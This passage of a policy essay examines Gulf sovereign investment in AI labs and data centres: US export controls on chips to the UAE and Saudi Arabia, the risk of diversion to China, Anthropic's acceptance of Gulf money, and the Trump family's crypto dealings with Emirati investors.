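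HUMAIN is also planning a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that would help it find customers. Amin said the fund would invest only in companies that agreed to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. PIF cannot attach such a condition to SpaceX shares it buys on the stock market.

### G42, China and Microsoft

G42 had close ties to China before it became Washington's main AI partner in the Gulf. It invested in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI during the Covid pandemic, and used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass advanced US technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on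 China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, which denied the allegations.

By then G42 had begun to move away from China. Peng Xiao said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both China and the United States. In February 2024 its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings, including its ByteDance shares. Lunate, the Abu Dhabi investment manager with links to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the investment arm's fund, so G42 separated from China more fully than Abu Dhabi did.

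Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances on security and responsible use, and G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The board seat gave Microsoft a way to monitor G42, and the investment gave it a commercial interest in keeping G42 acceptable to Washington. Microsoft is a useful monitor but hardly an independent one, because the same interest gives it a reason to play down minor breaches.

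### Chips announced, licensed and delivered

The agreements of May 2025 were much larger than anything the US government approved that year. The preliminary deal with the UAE covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Press reports at the time put the ceiling at 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. These totals came from frameworks and purchase plans, and each shipment still needed an export licence.

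| Buyer | Announced in 2025 | US approval | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Reportedly up to 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent, November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | Unknown |
| HUMAIN | Several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, November 2025 | AMD systems working by August 2026; total unknown |
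| Microsoft in the UAE | Part of the American companies' share | Equivalent of 60,400 older A100s, September 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s already there |

At HUMAIN's ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips would need only about 110 megawatts. Microsoft published figures in November 2025 but counted in A100s, a chip from 2020. One GB300 does the work of many A100s, so Microsoft's figures cannot be added to the others.

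The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the UAE into a group of close American allies and opened a route to AI chips without licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that only approved buyers can use this route. They include Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them. State-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies, so MGX still needs licences, although the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on its applications.

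The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. In September 2026 G42 executives were in preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, according to Hancock, who cites Bloomberg. Sheikh Tahnoon could lose control of G42 in a sale, but its data centres would still be on Emirati land.

The rule also affects the funds' investments abroad by reducing some mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

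Saudi Arabia has no comparable status, and HUMAIN still needs licences. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that bringing in outside investors would help HUMAIN prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

### Could chips or models reach China?

Critics of these deals worry that Chinese companies could obtain in the Gulf what Washington will not sell them directly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also objects to business ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family, cited reported concerns about diversion to China when the July rule came out. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system would end the administration's internal debates over licences for companies like G42. This criticism seems more telling to me, because officials who must approve each shipment have a regular chance to ask where the previous one went.

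Smuggling is probably the smaller danger at a site like Stargate UAE. The newest chips come in racks that weigh more than a tonne, and an inspector can count them. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the July rule requires the final recipient and all end users to be on the approved list.

A Chinese company could more plausibly rent chips in Abu Dhabi and use them over the internet without moving them. Critics raise this risk in Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). In Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security. The UAE had also promised Washington to protect American technology.

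Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has provided a firmer safeguard than promises. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes after delivery, and operators already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). G42's approved status does not exempt it from this requirement, because the July rule left restrictions of this type in force.

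The limit applies to the combined performance of the chips serving Chinese customers, including those in linked data centres. It equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023. The rule makes large, open rentals risky for a Gulf operator, but the operator could still rent out a smaller cluster. A customer could also hide its Chinese ownership behind a company registered elsewhere, and catching such a customer depends on how carefully the operator checks who is paying.

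The same rule formally abolished a US export control on model weights that the government had not enforced since May 2025. Protection now depends mainly on the labs' own security and their contracts with data centre operators. I think this gap matters more than smuggling, because a thief can copy weights without removing anything, so the lab may never notice.

Washington has also weakened its own case by allowing direct chip sales to Chinese companies, which Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) covered on 20 November. These sales make it harder to argue that any Chinese access through the Gulf would be intolerable, although American officials can choose the chips and buyers in a direct sale and cannot when chips are diverted through a third country.

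### Chipmakers and data centres abroad

Mubadala's main chip holding, GlobalFoundries, gives it little influence over the labs. Mubadala still owned about four-fifths of the company in 2025, but GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018 and now mainly makes chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's and AMD's leading AI chips.

MGX has invested in data centres abroad. In October 2025 it and two partners, BlackRock's infrastructure business and the data centre partnership that Kuwait's KIA had joined, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Aligned's operating and planned sites in North and South America have a total capacity of about 5 gigawatts, the same as the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. As a part-owner, MGX would earn rent and have some say over tenants, but American authorities would have the power to seize or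 close the US sites.

MGX plans a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, Nvidia and the French state bank Bpifrance. It is due to start operating in 2028. Qatar is trying to attract capital as well as export it. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by QIA, and the Canadian investment manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

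### The Iran war

Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that included a map and named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. No damage to Stargate UAE has been reported.

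The UAE has been rethinking the campus since the attacks, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase was to go ahead with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

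An effect on the funds' spending is much harder to find. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* covers a fundraising that closed four months after the war began, though some investors may have committed before it. MGX and QIA also bought more Anthropic shares after the fighting started, and HUMAIN said its timetable had not changed. PIF had announced its retreat from foreign investments well before the war. The funds might have spent more in peacetime, but nothing so far shows that the war made them cut their AI investments.

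## Arguments for and against taking Gulf money

In March 2024 the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its 7.84% stake in Anthropic to repay its customers. FTX had invested $500 million in the company in 2021. Several sovereign wealth funds were interested in the shares, and Anthropic had a say in who would buy them. It privately ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which relayed a CNBC report based on unnamed sources.

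Anthropic's objection did not extend to Abu Dhabi. FTX arranged to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that the largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, took 16.6 million shares for $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* linked ATIC to Mubadala. A company tied to the Abu Dhabi government thus acquired what was then about 3% of Anthropic. The payment went to FTX's estate, so Anthropic could still say it had never raised money from a Gulf state.

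### Amodei's memo

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Kylie Robison published the message in WIRED the next day, in *Leaked Memo*.

Amodei favoured taking Gulf money mainly because he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to it. He would have preferred a rule that bound every lab. Anthropic had lobbied against large AI data centres in the region because it expected companies to compete for closer ties with Gulf governments unless Washington stopped them. Washington did not, and Amodei concluded that Anthropic would suffer if it alone held back.

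He also set limits. Anthropic would accept only a narrow, purely financial investment, see how much it could raise on those terms, and refuse if investors asked for more. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. He thought an authoritarian government that held part of the AI supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies, whereas a shareholder would get only a financial return.

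The distinction is sound on control, since a small shareholder cannot cut the power to a data centre or copy a model from its machines. It is weaker on money, because Abu Dhabi can spend its profits from Anthropic shares on chips for Abu Dhabi, and MGX invests in both labs and data centres. Anthropic's terms cover what the investor receives from the company but don't restrict how it uses the proceeds.

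Six weeks after the memo, Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round at a $183 billion valuation, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported. MGX also became a shareholder.

### The charge of a double standard

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China. It argued that the US and its allies had to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party", because powerful AI could help such governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) pointed out that the paper did not mention the "Emirati dictatorship of Abu Dhabi", which owned part of Anthropic. Biddle accepted that the stake was probably small. Anthropic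 and G42 declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

Amodei had expected this sort of criticism and answered it in the memo. He argued that a company can consistently say nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly do it if it loses the argument and everyone else goes ahead. In the same way, someone can favour higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but not the complaint about candour. A company that takes money it would rather have seen banned can be expected to keep arguing for the ban and to be open about the money. The paper was about China, which may explain why it left out the Gulf investors. But Anthropic described the danger as authoritarian government in general, so leaving them out was a poor choice. A sentence disclosing the investments would have made Biddle's article much weaker.

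### Profits for unelected rulers

The complicity argument starts from the undisputed fact that a lab's Gulf shareholders make money when the lab does well. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes one very large example. Amodei acknowledged in the memo that the investment would probably enrich dictators and called this a real downside.

The next premise is that these rulers use their power badly. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of dissidents. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, PIF's chairman, had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering it.

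ToTok, an Emirati messaging app, is more closely linked to the people who now invest in AI. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the app was a spying tool for the UAE, citing American officials who knew of a classified assessment, according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). The app could reportedly track its users' conversations, movements, relationships and appointments, and the sounds and images on their phones. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, though Google cited only a "policy issue". ToTok's only registered shareholder was reportedly G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

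The UAE blocked internet calls on services such as Skype, so millions of people installed the free app that worked. They gave it access to their contacts and location, so it needed no sophisticated hacking. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who helped the newspaper, concluded that the app was probably part of a mass surveillance operation.

According to Dawn's *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool*, the UAE's telecoms regulator responded that Emirati law prohibited data breaches and unlawful interception, and that all certified apps complied. Giacomo Ziani, the app's co-creator, told the Associated Press that he knew of no ties between the project and the country's intelligence services. The regulator described the law rather than the app's behaviour, and Ziani could have been telling the truth without knowing who had access to the data. The American assessment remains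 classified, however, so outsiders cannot check the main evidence against the app.

The argument is weakest in claiming that investment profits would lead to harm. ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad together manage about $1.6 trillion, so a $20 billion gain adds little more than 1% to Abu Dhabi's assets. A surveillance app like ToTok costs far less than that, and the government could pay for one without any return on Anthropic. MGX would also have earned something by investing the same money elsewhere. The ToTok case is therefore a better reason to worry about selling AI services to Emirati government bodies, as OpenAI does through a G42 subsidiary, than about selling shares to MGX.

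The profits could also pay for hospitals after the oil runs out, which would benefit citizens who did not choose their rulers.

Amodei replied that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. He is right, but few critics hold a principle that strict. A lab could adopt the more modest rule of not inviting authoritarian governments into its private rounds, where it chooses the buyers. This would at least deny those governments the prestige of being a partner, which they may value more than another 1%, without making the lab responsible for everyone who profits from AI.

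Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic can no longer apply even this rule to most purchases of its shares, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy them on Nasdaq.

### Influence without votes

A Gulf fund with few or no votes could still influence a lab that hopes to raise more money from it. Suppose a lab expects to need another $20 billion next year and a fund might supply $5 billion of it. The lab's managers know that publicly criticizing the fund's government could cost them that money, so they may soften their criticism even if the fund makes no threat or request.

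Amodei himself wrote that the implied promise of future investment could give Gulf investors some soft power, and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He intended to resist such pressure, but that intention is not a safeguard and would be hardest to act on when the company was short of money.

A change in behaviour that the lab's other interests cannot explain would be better evidence of the investor's influence. For example, a lab might drop its opposition to Gulf data centres soon after a fund invests, or apply its rules on surveillance less strictly to an Emirati ministry than to a similar customer elsewhere. Internal messages in which staff mention the investor when discussing such a decision would be stronger evidence still. A meeting between a chief executive and a crown prince proves little, because companies court large customers whether or not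 those customers own shares in them.

By this test, there is little evidence against Anthropic. *2028* does not discuss Abu Dhabi, which could reflect deference but could equally be because the paper is about China. Anthropic is not on Washington's list of approved chip buyers in the UAE, which is at least consistent with Amodei's opposition to large training clusters there. However, self-censorship is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that it has not occurred.

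The pressure also depends on how easily a lab can raise money elsewhere. Since its IPO, Anthropic has been able to sell new shares to investors worldwide, so it depends little on any single fund's goodwill. OpenAI is more exposed because it needs capital and has both a government customer and a large planned site in one emirate. Refusing to accommodate the government could put all three at risk. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has made concessions to protect them.

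### Would a lab that refuses fall behind?

The competition argument holds only if Gulf money is hard to replace and rivals gain a real advantage by accepting it. It also depends on the often unstated assumption that the world would be worse off if the lab in question fell behind, which every lab is inclined to believe about itself.

Refusing Gulf money would not have kept it out of AI, because Anthropic's rivals were willing to take it. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* that OpenAI has discussed raising money from PIF, the sovereign wealth fund of Saudi Arabia, a country Anthropic had excluded in 2024. MGX backs several labs, so any billions that Anthropic turned away could have gone to OpenAI instead.

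Whether the money was hard to replace is easier to check now than it was in July 2025.

| Source of money for Anthropic in 2026 | Amount | Gulf role |
|---|---|---|
| February funding round | $30 billion | MGX co-led; QIA joined |
| May funding round | $65 billion | MGX and QIA joined; American firms led |
| IPO, new shares only | About $91.6 billion | MGX bought some |
| Amazon | Up to $25 billion | None |
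| Google | Up to $40 billion | None |

The amounts for Amazon and Google, from Quartz (2026), are commitments rather than payments, and part of them may also be counted in the May round. The two funding rounds and the IPO alone brought in about $187 billion. If the likelier estimate of its holding is right, MGX paid about $5 billion for its shares, less than 3% of that total. If QIA invested as much, the two funds' combined share would be just over 5%.

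Anthropic had other ways to pay for computing. In June 2026 a group that included the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom set out to raise about $35 billion to supply it with more than a gigawatt of computing power, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $47 billion by late May.

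Anthropic therefore very probably would have kept its place at the frontier in 2026 without Gulf money. MGX mattered more in February than these totals suggest, because it co-led the round, and a co-lead gives other investors confidence. Yet even if MGX had put its entire $5 billion into that round, Anthropic would have had to raise only a sixth of the money elsewhere to replace it. Three months later, Anthropic closed a round more than twice as large, led by American investors.

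Amodei could not have known this when he wrote the memo. Anthropic was worth far less then, and a fall in technology shares could have closed other sources of capital for a year or more. Seeking Gulf money was reasonable insurance against that risk. But Anthropic has so far received only a small fraction of the $100 billion in Gulf capital that he hoped to tap, and a lab that used his reasoning today would need to show that it had run out of other investors.

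### Tying the Gulf to the United States

OpenAI defends its work in the Gulf mainly on political grounds. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres and supply AI to foreign governments, and presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI" as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. Its first project was Stargate UAE. The slogan sits awkwardly with the UAE's absolute monarchy, but the strategic argument behind it should be judged separately. According to that argument, if American companies turn the Gulf away, Chinese companies will take their place and Washington will lose its influence over how the region uses AI.

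G42's break with China and the conditions Abu Dhabi accepted in exchange for chips are good evidence for the premise that Washington could win the Gulf over.

China's ability to replace American companies is less certain. Chinese manufacturers have struggled to make enough advanced chips for their own market, so Abu Dhabi could not simply have ordered a campus of the same quality from Huawei. Washington can ask more of Gulf states when the Chinese alternative is weaker.

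A bigger difficulty is that the argument supports selling chips much better than it supports taking investment. G42 had turned away from China before MGX existed. It wanted American hardware, and Washington can withhold future shipments and spare parts if G42 breaks the terms. MGX's shares in Anthropic or OpenAI give Washington no such leverage. They give Abu Dhabi a financial reason to want American labs to succeed, but a fund can own stock in an American company and still do business in China, as many American funds do.

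Closer ties also give Gulf governments more influence in Washington. According to Fitzgerald, the UAE sent a delegation to deepen its contacts with American companies at the time of Anthropic's IPO. Officials in Washington listen more sympathetically to an investor with stakes in several of the most valuable American companies, including on subjects such as arms sales. Supporters of the policy see this influence as a normal consequence of an alliance, while critics of the UAE's human rights record consider it a large part of the problem with taking Gulf money.

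### The Trump family's crypto company

Two deals involving World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that the Trump family helped found in 2024, raise the separate question of whether Emirati money influenced American chip policy. The labs were not parties to either deal.

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, two associates of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million through a company he backed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal about a year later. World Liberty then confirmed it to Weiss, whose *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026) notes that both signatories also hold senior positions at G42. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that $187 million of the first $250 million instalment was directed to Trump family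 entities and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff. Witkoff is Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of World Liberty, according to Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026).

The other deal involved MGX, which invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance in 2025 and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer usually puts the dollars it receives into safe assets such as short-term government debt and keeps the interest. At an interest rate of 4%, World Liberty would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation, although the $2 billion itself was not its to spend. MGX's choice of USD1 also made a very new coin look established.

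| Date | World Liberty deals | US decisions on chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon signs for 49% | |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its Binance investment | |
| May 2025 | World Liberty reveals that MGX will pay in USD1 | Preliminary agreement on chips for the UAE |
| November 2025 | | G42 and HUMAIN each approved for up to 35,000 chips |
| July 2026 | | UAE gains a route to chips without licences |

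World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any claim of a connection to the administration's chip decisions was "100% false", and that it was ridiculous to hold a private American company to a unique standard when it raised capital. The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest.

The reported payments cast doubt on the description of the sale as raising capital. At least 87% of the first instalment was earmarked for entities linked to the two families, which looks more like owners selling part of their business than a company raising money to grow. The White House's defence is also incomplete, because a trust run by the president's children does not remove his financial interest. In November 2026 he was defending his decision to keep a stake in World Liberty, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons'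 Crypto Business* (2026).

A conflict of interest exists when an official stands to gain privately from people affected by official decisions. By this ordinary definition the conflict is real, even without proof that a particular decision was bought. However, no public evidence has shown that the money changed chip policy. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes renewed scrutiny of the timing, but the order of events cannot settle whether the money influenced policy. The administration also had commercial and strategic reasons to sell chips to the Gulf.

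Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN received approval for the same number of chips as G42 in the same month, without any known Saudi stake in World Liberty. This suggests that a payment to World Liberty was not necessary. The comparison is imperfect because PIF had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, a Saudi developer pays to use the Trump name, and the UAE has since obtained better terms than Saudi Arabia. Testimony or internal records showing that officials overrode security advice because of the World Liberty investment would be much stronger evidence than the timing or this comparison.
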